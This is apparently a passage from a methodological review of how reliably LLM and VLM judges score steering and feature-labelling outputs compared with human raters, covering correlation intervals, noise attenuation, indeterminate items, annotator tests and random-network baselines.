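Reporting a separate correlation for each of the four methods in the LENS study would give only rough estimates. With 20 outputs, an observed r of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77, so it could reflect almost no agreement or very good agreement. The researchers could use the data better by following Landesberg's approach, which is to subtract each method's average from its scores and calculate one correlation from all 75 items. An r of 0.5 would then have an interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.66.

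### When similar outputs lower the correlation

A narrow range of quality lowers the correlation instead. If the judge's errors stayed the same size but a new sample had half the spread in human scores, an r of 0.747 would fall to about 0.49, because the errors would be larger relative to the differences between outputs. The same judge can therefore have a high correlation with human scores on a mixed sample and a low one on a sample of similar outputs.

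*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* is a useful comparison because it used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as a judge. In its human study, 23 people rated 296 texts from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Human and judge scores correlated at ρ = 0.548 for the concept but only 0.194 for fluency. People gave 228 of the 296 texts the top fluency score, so the human scores varied little. The judge was stricter, scoring 0.33 points lower on average.

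The paper attributes the low fluency correlation to these two causes. Strictness alone wouldn't lower ρ, which depends only on how the texts are ranked. But the judge gave 175 texts a fluency score of 1, so at least 107 texts received a 2 from people and a 1 from the judge. The judge gave different scores to texts that people considered equally fluent. It may have detected real flaws that people overlooked, or its lower scores may have been partly arbitrary. Most texts had only one human rater, which also tends to weaken the correlation.

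Despite these disagreements, the judge and people ranked all five methods in the same order by overall score. The researchers' own method averaged 1.01 from both, while the runner-up averaged 0.66 from the judge and 0.50 from people.

Xu also attributes a low correlation to a narrow range of outputs. The overall ρ was 0.663, but it was 0.807 for Qwen-2.5-14B, 0.604 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.502 for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering changed Llama's outputs the least, so the judge and people had smaller differences to rank. This explanation is plausible, but each model's value comes from only 30 items. The approximate intervals are 0.62 to 0.91 for Qwen and 0.16 to 0.74 for Llama, so chance may account for part of the gap.

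Xu's sample also combined outputs of very different quality. People rated the analogies 3.80 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for one, 3.16 when the researcher steered the model, and 1.32 when it received an ordinary prompt without steering. The judge's ability to recognise the last group could explain part of the correlation. Combining conditions may have raised the correlation for each model, while Llama's weak response to steering lowered it.

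Researchers can also widen the range deliberately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human ratings with those of several text-only judges on 300 responses, drawn from the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the judges' scores. This shows raters the whole range, but it also raises the agreement statistics, and the paper warns readers to treat them as specific to that sample. Taking 20 outputs from each method in the LENS study probably had a similar effect, because it guaranteed many failures alongside the successes.

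### Which comparisons the human ratings support

The human medians don't depend on the judge, so they are direct evidence about the methods. The median for LENS was 1.3 points higher than the medians for VL-SAE and DiffMeans, on a scale that ends at 2. Kachko and colleagues report no significance test or interval for this difference, but with 20 outputs per method, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The human study therefore supports the claim that LENS steered the sampled outputs more successfully than these two baselines.

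It is less clear how far this result extends. VL-SAE steered toward its own concepts, so some of its disadvantage could come from the concepts rather than the method. The paper also doesn't report which layers or steering strengths the human-rated outputs came from. The layer matters because the judge often scored DiffMeans higher than LENS in late layers when the target was a region that responds mainly to text.

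The exact sizes of the differences in the automated results still depend on the judge. In one set of conditions, LENS scored 1.307 and VL-SAE 0.227, which the paper describes as 5.7 times the baseline score. If the judge had scored both methods 0.2 points too low, the true ratio would be about 3.5. The human study can't check each of these figures, because people rated only 20 outputs from each method, while the main automated results cover 24 conditions (two models, two layers and six combinations of steered tokens and target regions).

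The comparison between LENS and prompting is much less certain. LENS had the higher median overall (1.64 to 1.43) and on Qwen3-VL-8B (1.43 to 0.91), but prompting was slightly ahead on LLaVA-1.5 (1.84 to 1.81). If the outputs were split evenly between the two models, each per-model median comes from only ten texts, and a few different texts could change it considerably.

The judge scored far more outputs, but its scores can settle the comparison between LENS and prompting only if it can rank good outputs and scores both methods by the same standard. For instance, a prompted text may repeat the words of the label, and the judge might score such texts higher than people do. The correlation of 0.73 is weak evidence on either point because half of the outputs came from the two methods that mostly failed. The correlation for only LENS and prompting would be more relevant, but an r of 0.5 over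 those 40 outputs would still have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.70.

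## How reliable the human ratings are

A correlation between a judge and human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how well the raters agree with one another, and the same is true of the κ of 0.62 for cross-modal steering. Knowing how well the raters agree lets researchers estimate how much of the disagreement between the judge and the raters comes from each.

### How noise lowers a correlation

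Raters lose concentration, and the same person may give a borderline output a 1 in the morning and a 2 in the afternoon. A standard way to allow for this is to treat each rating as a true score plus random noise, where the true score is the average an output would get from a very large number of similar raters. Noise weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a judge and a human reference:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of judge × reliability of human reference).

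The true r is the Pearson correlation that would remain if neither set of scores contained noise. For a single rater, reliability is the correlation between two such raters who score the same outputs independently. If that value is R, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R].

The table shows the results of both formulas for a judge with no noise and a true r of 0.8, when a single rater's reliability is 0.5.

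| Raters in the average | Reliability of the average | Observed r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The judge is the same in every row, and only the human reference improves. Both formulas assume the errors are random and unrelated to one another.

Automated scoring tends to be highly repeatable, so assuming that the judge has no noise is often close to correct. A consistent mistake, such as always overrating outputs that contain the label's words, lowers the true r but leaves the judge's reliability high.

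In the LENS study, judge scores correlated at r = 0.747 with averages of ten human ratings. Under the same formulas, removing the noise from the human scores would raise the correlation only to 0.78 if a single rater's reliability was 0.5, and to 0.83 if it was 0.3. Noise in the human ratings therefore probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

### Comparing a judge with a person fairly

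In the table's example, the judge's scores correlate at 0.76 with the average of ten people's ratings, while two people's ratings correlate at 0.50. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of ten ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. Reporting them side by side could wrongly suggest that the judge agrees with people far better than people agree with each other.

A fair comparison measures one rater and the judge against the same reference. One rater would correlate at 0.67 with the average of the other nine, and the judge at 0.76, so the judge's lead shrinks from 0.26 to 0.09. The judge still does better than one person because it has no random noise, but the average of two people would correlate slightly better with the true scores (0.82 against the judge's 0.80).

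A judge can agree with people as closely as they agree with each other without measuring the same thing. The original *AxBench* check found a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and people and 0.57 among the people. If both figures come from pairs of individual raters and the judge had no noise, its true correlation with people, corrected for noise in the ratings, was 0.58 / √0.57, or about 0.77. The true correlation would be about 1 if the judge was as noisy as a person.

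### Clear items and disputed items

A single coefficient also combines items that people find easy with items they disagree on. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in several text datasets. In one of these, MNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A text-only judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered each item 20 times, and the paper compares its most common answer with the human majority. The table gives Krippendorff's α for one part of MNLI.

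| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge contradicted about 11% of the unanimous human answers, and about 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Careless rating is unlikely to explain these contradictions, since five people would have had to make the same mistake. Over all items, the judge seems to do as well as people, but this result depends on the disputed items, where people agree so little with one another that almost any sensible answer compares well.

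An agreement of 1.00 is too strict a standard for comparing the judge with one person, because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement. A sixth person would probably also have disagreed with some of the unanimous answers. The human column compares individuals with each other, while the judge column compares one majority with another, which favours the judge on disputed items. The 11% is more informative than the difference between 1.00 and 0.83.

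Elangovan and colleagues used simulated data to show that a random labeller can appear to be a better rater than people when the people often disagree. They gave each item two simulated human labels and added a third labeller that answered at random. On a yes-or-no question, the random labeller agrees with each person half the time. If the two people disagree on 60% of the items, they agree with each other only 40% of the time, which is less often than either agrees with the random labeller.

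They also argue that common agreement coefficients are poorly suited to judges, because they were designed for interchangeable raters whose errors are mostly random. Repeating the rating reveals random errors, because the answers change. On MNLI, the judge's 20 answers agreed with one another at an α of 0.96, so running it again would have reproduced most of its mistakes.

### When more than one rating is defensible

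The correction for attenuation and the Spearman-Brown formula treat disagreement as noise around a single true score, but some items don't have one. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether the blur on the water in Mazur and colleagues' images still counted as a reflection. Averaging the scores of more raters would give a more precise number but wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

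Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They distinguish three causes of variation in human ratings:

- People may interpret the item or the instructions differently.
- They may make mistakes.
- They may consider several answers reasonable but have to pick one, which is called forced choice.

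The alternative to forced choice is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

Making raters choose one answer can hide that they find both acceptable. Suppose a steered text describes a huge white animal on the ice but never names a polar bear. When asked whether the text is about polar bears, 20% of raters accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", and 60% accept both. If those who accept both choose "no" nine times out of ten, 26% of all raters answer "yes". If they choose "yes" nine times out of ten, 74% do. The majority answer changes even though the raters' views of the text are the same in both cases.

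This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are borderline in this way, and people answer "no" to all of them. Judge A is right about the 60 clear outputs but answers "yes" to every borderline one. Judge B answers "no" to every borderline output but gets ten clear ones wrong. Forced-choice agreement is 60% for A and 90% for B, so researchers would pick B, even though ten of its answers are wrong and all of A's are defensible.

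A would still be a poor source for a success rate, because its "yes" answers would raise the rate by 40 percentage points. Researchers would need a rule for borderline outputs, such as a "maybe" option that raters must use whenever "yes" and "no" both seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues note that such an option removes the ambiguity from a yes-or-no question.

One experiment tested this problem by having five commercial language models rate whether text was toxic. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The experiment didn't involve images or steering, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but borderline outputs are common in steering studies too.

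### The alternative annotator test

None of these coefficients comes with a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that compares the judge with individual annotators. It needs at least three annotators and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how closely the omitted annotator matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer. For numerical scores, it is the typical size of the difference (the root mean squared error).
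3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted annotator, p_J, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge, p_A. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether p_J is significantly greater than p_A − ε. The margin ε allows the judge to be slightly worse because it is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators for whom the result is significant, and the judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

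Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose the judge and an annotator tie on 70 of 100 outputs, the judge is closer to the others on 12, and the annotator is closer on 18. Then p_J is 0.82 and p_A is 0.88. With ε = 0.2 the judge wins (p ≈ 0.006), but with ε = 0.1 the result isn't significant (p ≈ 0.23). A judge can therefore win against an annotator who is closer to the others more often than it is. Passing the test shows that the judge is not much worse than at least half of the annotators.

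The researchers tried six models on ten datasets, two of which included images. Nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed, though on one of them, a set of ratings of text summaries, models passed only when the prompt included example answers. The dataset most similar to scoring steered images was a set of photographs of skin lesions, which six skilled annotators had scored for features such as colour and asymmetry. Four models that accept images had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.67 to 0.73, but their winning rates ranged from 0 to 1. This may be because the test, unlike a correlation, penalises a judge that consistently scores too high or too low. All four passed on questions about colour but did poorly on shape. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

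A known problem with the test is that even a good judge may fail if the annotators are inconsistent. When the remaining annotators contradict one another, chance largely determines whether the judge or the omitted annotator is closer to them. Calderon and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, since a failure can alert researchers to unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. With many items, however, the margin ε can also let an uninformative judge pass. If the judge and all the annotators guessed at random, p_J and p_A would be equal on average, and a large enough sample would show that the difference is smaller than ε, so the judge would pass.

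Researchers could also make the test easier by recruiting weak annotators, deliberately or to save money. Suppose a judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 85% of 100 outputs, and ε is 0.1. The judge would usually fail against three annotators who are each right 95% of the time. If researchers replaced two of them with people who are right only 70% of the time, the judge would usually beat those two and pass with a winning rate of 0.67. A winning rate is therefore hard to interpret without evidence that the annotators were competent.

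Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) applied the test in an interpretability paper, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, which used SAE features to remove concepts such as Harry Potter from a language model's parameters. To check whether the knowledge was gone, they asked the model questions and had a text-only judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare the model's answers with the correct ones. Three graduate students made the same comparison for 120 questions. With ε = 0.1, the winning rate was 0.67, so the judge won against two of the three students.

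Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027 and conclude that the judge's decisions "can be confidently relied on". That is reasonable for this task, in which the judge was given the correct answer. Deciding whether a steered text is about a concept leaves more room for disagreement, and the result doesn't show that the same judge could do it. Their description of the test also omits how often the students agreed with one another, which would help show how demanding the test was.

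### Blind ratings and acceptance audits

The methods above require independent ratings, meaning that each rater works without seeing the judge's answer or another rater's. Zeng and colleagues' reviewers worked independently when they compared steered and unsteered outputs. Ratings from an acceptance audit are not independent, because reviewers see the judge's answer and decide whether to accept it.

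*OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how learning to generate images affects a model's ability to understand them, included an audit of this kind. The researchers used three VLMs to sort thousands of questions about images into 25 visual skills, such as counting or judging depth. Each VLM saw the image and question and chose a skill, and the researchers kept the questions on which at least two VLMs agreed. Four people then reviewed 250 of these questions. They saw the chosen skill and could accept it, replace it or mark it as unsure. They accepted it in 378 of 400 decisions (94.5%), replaced it in 10 and were unsure in 12.

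These reviewers may have anchored on the VLMs' labels, meaning that they stayed close to an answer they had already seen. Rejecting a label also took more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer had to find a better one among 25 options. If reviewers would have chosen the VLMs' label 80% of the time without seeing it, and when shown it also accepted it in three-quarters of the remaining cases because it looked plausible, the acceptance rate would be 95%. The audit would give the same result if reviewers would nearly always have chosen the same label themselves.

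Anchoring also affects the agreement among the reviewers. Ge and colleagues counted an accepted label as the reviewer's own choice and found a Cohen's κ of 0.91 to 0.98 between pairs of reviewers. But two reviewers who would have picked different skills count as agreeing if both accept the label shown, so this κ can't be used as the human reliability in the attenuation formula. The sample was also easier than the original collection, because the researchers had already removed questions on which the VLMs disagreed and others that didn't fit the categories.

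An audit like this is evidence that few of the labels are plainly wrong. For indeterminate items, checking for plainly wrong labels may even be more useful, since more than one label can be reasonable. But the 94.5% can't be compared with agreement rates from blind studies. The check in *Many Are My Names* was partly blind, because its annotators read the judge's description of a steering effect but not its decision about each response.

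### "As good as a human"

Claims that a VLM judge matches people often rest on comparisons like the one in *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark tests how well image generators combine several reference pictures while following visual instructions, such as boxes that show where each object should go. VLM judges and people scored 168 generated images on six criteria. For the average of the six scores, the correlation (r) was 0.78 between GPT-5 and the human raters, and 0.80 among the human raters.

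With 168 images, the 95% interval for GPT-5's correlation of 0.78 is about 0.71 to 0.83, so the 0.02 gap between it and the human figure of 0.80 could easily be chance. The meaning of the gap also depends on how many people's ratings went into each figure. If both figures compare single raters, and GPT-5's scores have no noise, GPT-5's correlation with the true scores is 0.78 / √0.80, or 0.87, almost the same as a single person's, which would be √0.80, or 0.89. But if 0.80 is the correlation between pairs of individuals and 0.78 compares GPT-5 with an average of three people, GPT-5's correlation with the true scores is only about 0.81. A person compared with such an average would reach about 0.86, against GPT-5's 0.78.

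The results for separate criteria are less even.

| Criterion | GPT-5 with people | Gemini 2.5 Flash with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the text instruction | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Matching the reference pictures | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Following the visual instructions | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Leaving out boxes and arrows | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Coherence of the scene | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
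| Visual quality | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Gemini had trouble with visual instructions, the main subject of the benchmark, even though its average scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings. GPT-5 matches human raters on visual quality, but they agree with one another much less on this criterion than on most of the others. Oshima and colleagues gave the judges strict rules for the first five criteria, such as a cap on the score if an object sticks out of its box, but set no such limits for visual quality. Deciding whether steering has damaged an image takes a similar judgement, and matching people on it is not a demanding standard.

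A VLM can agree with a group of human raters more often than a single rater does. In *VLIC*, Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Flash an original image and two compressed versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. At least three people answered the same question for each of 5,401 sets of images. The VLM chose the version that people preferred 83.8% of the time. When the researchers held out one person's answer and compared it with the others, it matched 72.2% of the time.

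They attribute this to noise in the human answers, because the compressed images were nearly identical to the originals. A simple calculation supports this. If each person independently picks the closer image 80% of the time, two people would agree on 68% of the sets, and a scorer that always picks the closer image would match the majority of three people on about 90%. LPIPS, a much simpler measure of image similarity that can't follow instructions, scored 92.3% on the same images, well ahead of the VLM. A scorer can therefore outperform one person on this task without anything like human judgement.

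The order reversed on BAPPS, an older dataset with more visible distortions, where a single person scored 74.0%, LPIPS 69.6% and the VLM 69.4%. The VLM was also noisy on very similar images, sometimes changing its preference when the two versions swapped places. Sargent and colleagues reduced this noise by asking in both orders and combining several runs, and the VLM's accuracy on BAPPS rose with the number of runs before levelling off. Within a single steering study, a VLM might likewise beat any one reviewer at low strengths, where steered and unsteered images barely differ, but fall behind once the changes are obvious.

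## When judge and raters agree and the interpretability claim still fails

A VLM judge could match careful human raters on every item in a large sample, and a claim that relies on its scores could still be wrong. To get from "the judge agrees with people" to "this label says what the feature represents" or "this method steers better", researchers must also assume that:

- the rubric measures the property in the claim;
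- the images or texts that raters see are typical of the feature;
- the items in the human check resemble the ones that only the judge scored;
- the result depends on this feature in this trained network, so a random direction or an untrained network wouldn't produce it too.

Raters normally use the same rubric and see the same evidence as the judge, so their agreement with it can't test the rubric or the evidence. Measuring agreement also involves no comparison with a random feature or network.

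### A shared rubric can have a shared flaw

Xu had people score analogies using the judge's exact rubric. This is a sensible test of whether the judge applies the rubric as people do, but it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. Suppose a rubric for "polar bears" gives full marks to any text about Arctic animals. People and the judge could agree that a story about walruses deserves full marks, even though it isn't about polar bears.

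*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which used a text-only judge to detect concepts such as joy and depression, tried to prevent this kind of error by adding examples to the prompt of related but distinct concepts that should not count. For "polar bears", these might include grizzly bears and snow.

Xu's results also provide a partial check on what the rubric measured. Human ratings of analogy quality correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy scores as with its scores for fluency or following instructions, so the raters and the judge were probably not just rewarding well-written text.

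Disagreement can expose an unclear rubric. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers themselves rated 1,200 steered texts without knowing where each one came from. A text-only judge agreed with them reasonably well on the concept and on fluency, but less well on whether the text followed the instruction. In 176 cases the researchers saw only a weak relation to the instruction and gave a 1, while the judge gave a 2. This mismatch accounted for most of the difference in agreement between the criteria, which suggests that the rubric doesn't specify how close the relation must be. If the researchers and the judge had happened to interpret it the same way, nobody would have noticed the ambiguity.

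### The strongest activations can be outliers

Top activations can hide how broad or narrow a feature is, and sometimes they aren't typical of it. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid et al., 2026) studies labels that VLMs wrote for features of image encoders, and gives the example of a feature for hypochromasia, unusually pale staining of a tissue sample. Such a feature may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. Someone who saw only those images would reasonably label the feature "empty slides", and both a pathologist and a VLM judge would approve the label.

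To measure the problem, Meissen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write labels and then use each one to sort up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature. For tissue slides, labels written from the most strongly activating images had an average F1 of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for labels written from a wider range of activations. For satellite images, the figures were 65.0% and 71.2%. Raters who compared each label only with the top images would probably have missed this difference. On computer-generated faces, where outliers are less of a problem, the strongest images worked almost as well as any other choice.

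### Plausible labels for untrained networks

A label can also describe a feature's activations correctly when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on five versions of Pythia, a family of text-only language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

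| Version | Difference from the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Initial | Has the weights from before training began |
| Randomised | Has random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | Has random weights, but keeps the trained vectors that stand for each token |
| Control | Has trained weights, but receives a new random vector for a token each time it occurs |

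The SAEs themselves were always trained on data, usually 100 million tokens of text. Heap and colleagues then picked 100 random features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature and also acted as the judge. In the main test, the judge received a passage with certain tokens marked and used the label to decide whether those tokens activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

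In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. A second test, in which the judge looked for passages containing an activating token, gave similar results.

The exceptions were small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, whose randomised versions scored relatively low. The gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Their own evidence comes from one model family, and they repeated the comparison with several random seeds only for the smallest model.

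The likely explanation is that a random network still carries information about its input. A token such as "papers" enters as the same vector each time, so it leaves a trace in later layers that an SAE can detect. In an untrained model, one feature responded to "papers", and its label described written documents such as academic papers and court documents. In a randomised model, a feature that responded to "small" had a label about adjectives of size. The control removes such traces by changing each token's vector every time. Heap and colleagues use simplified models to show that random networks can preserve or even strengthen this kind of structure, but they leave the exact cause open.

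Checking the judge against human raters would not have exposed any of this. A rater and the judge would both correctly predict from the label about documents that the feature responds to "papers", but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about documents. Raters can't detect that mistake by comparing labels with passages, because the passages look much the same whether the activations came from a trained network or a random one.

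The networks did differ in which tokens their features responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate labels, while features of the randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average label score is insufficient evidence that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, not that they find nothing.

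The same result may not hold for VLM judges and image features, but an untrained vision network gets above-chance Machine Interpretability Scores, which suggests that the concern applies there too.

### Good labels are a weak guide to steering

Steering a feature may not work even when its label describes something the network has learned. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). They scored each SAE's interpretability by having a text-only judge use the labels to predict which passages activate its features. They then steered the models toward 100 concepts per SAE and scored the outputs with the *AxBench* rubric.

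SAEs with better labels tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak (Kendall's τ_b = 0.298, 95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Without ties, this would mean that the SAE with the higher label score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship also depended on sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 active features, τ_b was 0.54, and among those with about 520 it was −0.22. Both values are imprecise because each comes from only 15 SAEs.

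Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, but τ_b fell to 0.08, with an interval that included 0. The fall is hard to interpret because the label score still covered the whole SAE while the steering score now covered only the selected features, and that mismatch alone could have lowered τ_b.

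Both scores came from judges, and random errors in either would lower τ_b, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show how closely the two scores match for single features. It is still good evidence that a label score can't replace a steering test, however well people agree with the judge that produced it. A feature may track a concept closely even if later layers make little use of it.

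### New outputs bring new errors

A judge's rate of agreement with human raters can change with the items being scored. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two people reviewed a text-only judge's labels for 100 outputs and marked whether they agreed. They accepted 99% of its labels for sentiment but only 73% for fluency. They accepted 89% for formality overall, but only 55% for outputs in the "informal" category. Steering a model toward informal language would produce mostly informal outputs, so the 89% figure would greatly overstate the judge's reliability on them.

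Changing the steering strength can have a similar effect. The human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used only the settings that had worked best for each method in the main experiments, so it tested the judge on few of the failures that occur when steering is much too weak or too strong. The human ratings support comparing the methods at those settings, but provide much less support for the search that found the settings.

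Steering may fail differently at different layers. At one layer it might make the model repeat a word, and at another produce fluent text on the wrong subject. A judge could be good at spotting repetition but poor at noticing a subtle change of subject. The original *AxBench* check covered only layer 20 of one model, so it doesn't establish whether the judge can detect other kinds of failure. The judge's accuracy may also vary by concept. Kachko and colleagues steered mainly toward preselected, concrete concepts, so their human ratings provide little evidence of how well the judge scores vague ones.

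Confidence intervals usually leave out uncertainty in the judging. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which relies on the *AxBench* check, reports intervals that account for the choice of concepts but, as the paper notes, not for this uncertainty. If the judge overrates a method in every sample, adding more concepts will narrow the interval around a score that is too high.

Using a different judge can also change the results. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used two text-only judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, to compare steered with unsteered answers. When neither judge called a tie, they chose the same answer 73% of the time. The paper's proposed correction to existing steering methods improved all four methods tested according to DeepSeek, but only three according to GPT-4o. A human check of one judge is therefore weak support for another, and an updated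 model that keeps its old name should count as a different judge until someone has compared it with the old version.

### Selecting results with the judge

Researchers often use the judge's scores to choose which results to report, which makes the judge's errors matter more. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, a concept's overall score is the highest score it reached at any steering strength. Taking the highest of several scores favours those that the judge overrated. If a method's true average were 0.5 at each of 14 strengths, and the judge's averages had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 14 would be about 0.67 on average. With only two strengths it would be about 0.56, so a method could look better just because researchers tried more settings.

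In their basic steering test, Wang and colleagues chose the strength on five instructions and calculated the score on five others. A lucky score on the first five is unlikely to recur on the rest. But using separate instructions doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently, because those recur in both sets.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features and only ten of them steer the model properly. The judge passes all ten, but it also passes 2% of the failures, perhaps because their outputs repeat words from the label. That adds about 20 false successes, so two-thirds of the features it passes don't work. Human raters checking a random sample would still agree with the judge about 98% of the time. To find the problem, they would have to rate the features that passed.

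Repeated tuning makes this worse, because each round keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it scores wrongly. Image steering seems particularly vulnerable. Zeng and colleagues found that the concept rate for images kept rising as they increased the steering strength. Someone who tuned only for that rate would choose the highest strength, where the result depends heavily on whether a separate quality judge detects the damage.

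### Agreement between models

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers may want to check a judge against itself or another model instead. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested both options with two text-only judges small enough to run locally. The judges scored 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses without seeing the judges' scores, and they agreed very closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs.

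| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score (r) | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of the error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

LLaMA repeated its scores more reliably than Qwen did, yet its scores were further from the human scores on every measure in the table. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap, since the nine raters hardly disagreed.

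The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531, higher than either judge's correlation with the annotators (0.275 and 0.340). If the judges had only the quality that annotators also saw in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09. Most of their agreement must therefore come from tendencies they share with each other but not with the annotators. A researcher with no human ratings could easily have mistaken this agreement for evidence of accuracy.

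These judges are small and far from the strongest available, and larger ones would probably agree more closely with people. The human agreement is also unusually high for ratings of open-ended text, so most studies won't have such a clear reference. But one clear example is enough to show that a judge can be consistent, and agree moderately well with another judge, while often being wrong.

Shared errors are an even greater concern when one model does several jobs. *MetaSteer* points out that steering studies often use a single model to both generate and evaluate outputs. In Heap and colleagues' study, the same model wrote and judged the labels. A VLM that misses the branches and labels a feature "bird" will probably miss them again when it judges the label.

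Using different models to write and judge the labels helps to some extent. Meissen and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL write labels for the face images, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For most methods of choosing images by activation, Qwen's labels scored about as well as GPT-4.1's own or slightly better, so there is little sign that GPT-4.1 favoured its own labels. The two models could still share a weakness that neither comparison would reveal.

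### The case against relying on people

Human ratings also have serious weaknesses. People who see only empty slides will make the same mistake as a VLM. Their ratings can also be noisy, as they were in the *CLIP-Dissect* and original *AxBench* studies. Someone could reasonably argue that researchers should spend less on raters and more on tests whose correct answers don't depend on human opinion.

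One such test uses features whose meaning is already known. Meissen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find directions for known attributes of computer-generated faces, then had the VLM label those directions as if their meaning were unknown. The VLM's labels had an F1 of 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the correct labels, which fell short of 100% because the directions didn't match the attributes perfectly. The result is encouraging for using a VLM as labeller and judge, but attributes such as glasses and hats are much easier to name than many SAE features.

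Testing an SAE on data with known features can also show what it has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Human ratings of the SAEs' features could not have shown this, because raters never see the features that an SAE fails to find. However, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text and images.

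A second approach is to repeat an evaluation after replacing parts of the system with random values, as Heap and colleagues did with the network. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point. With a text-only judge, this version's labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

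The SAEs in this baseline were not fully random and had considerable room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction unrelated to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

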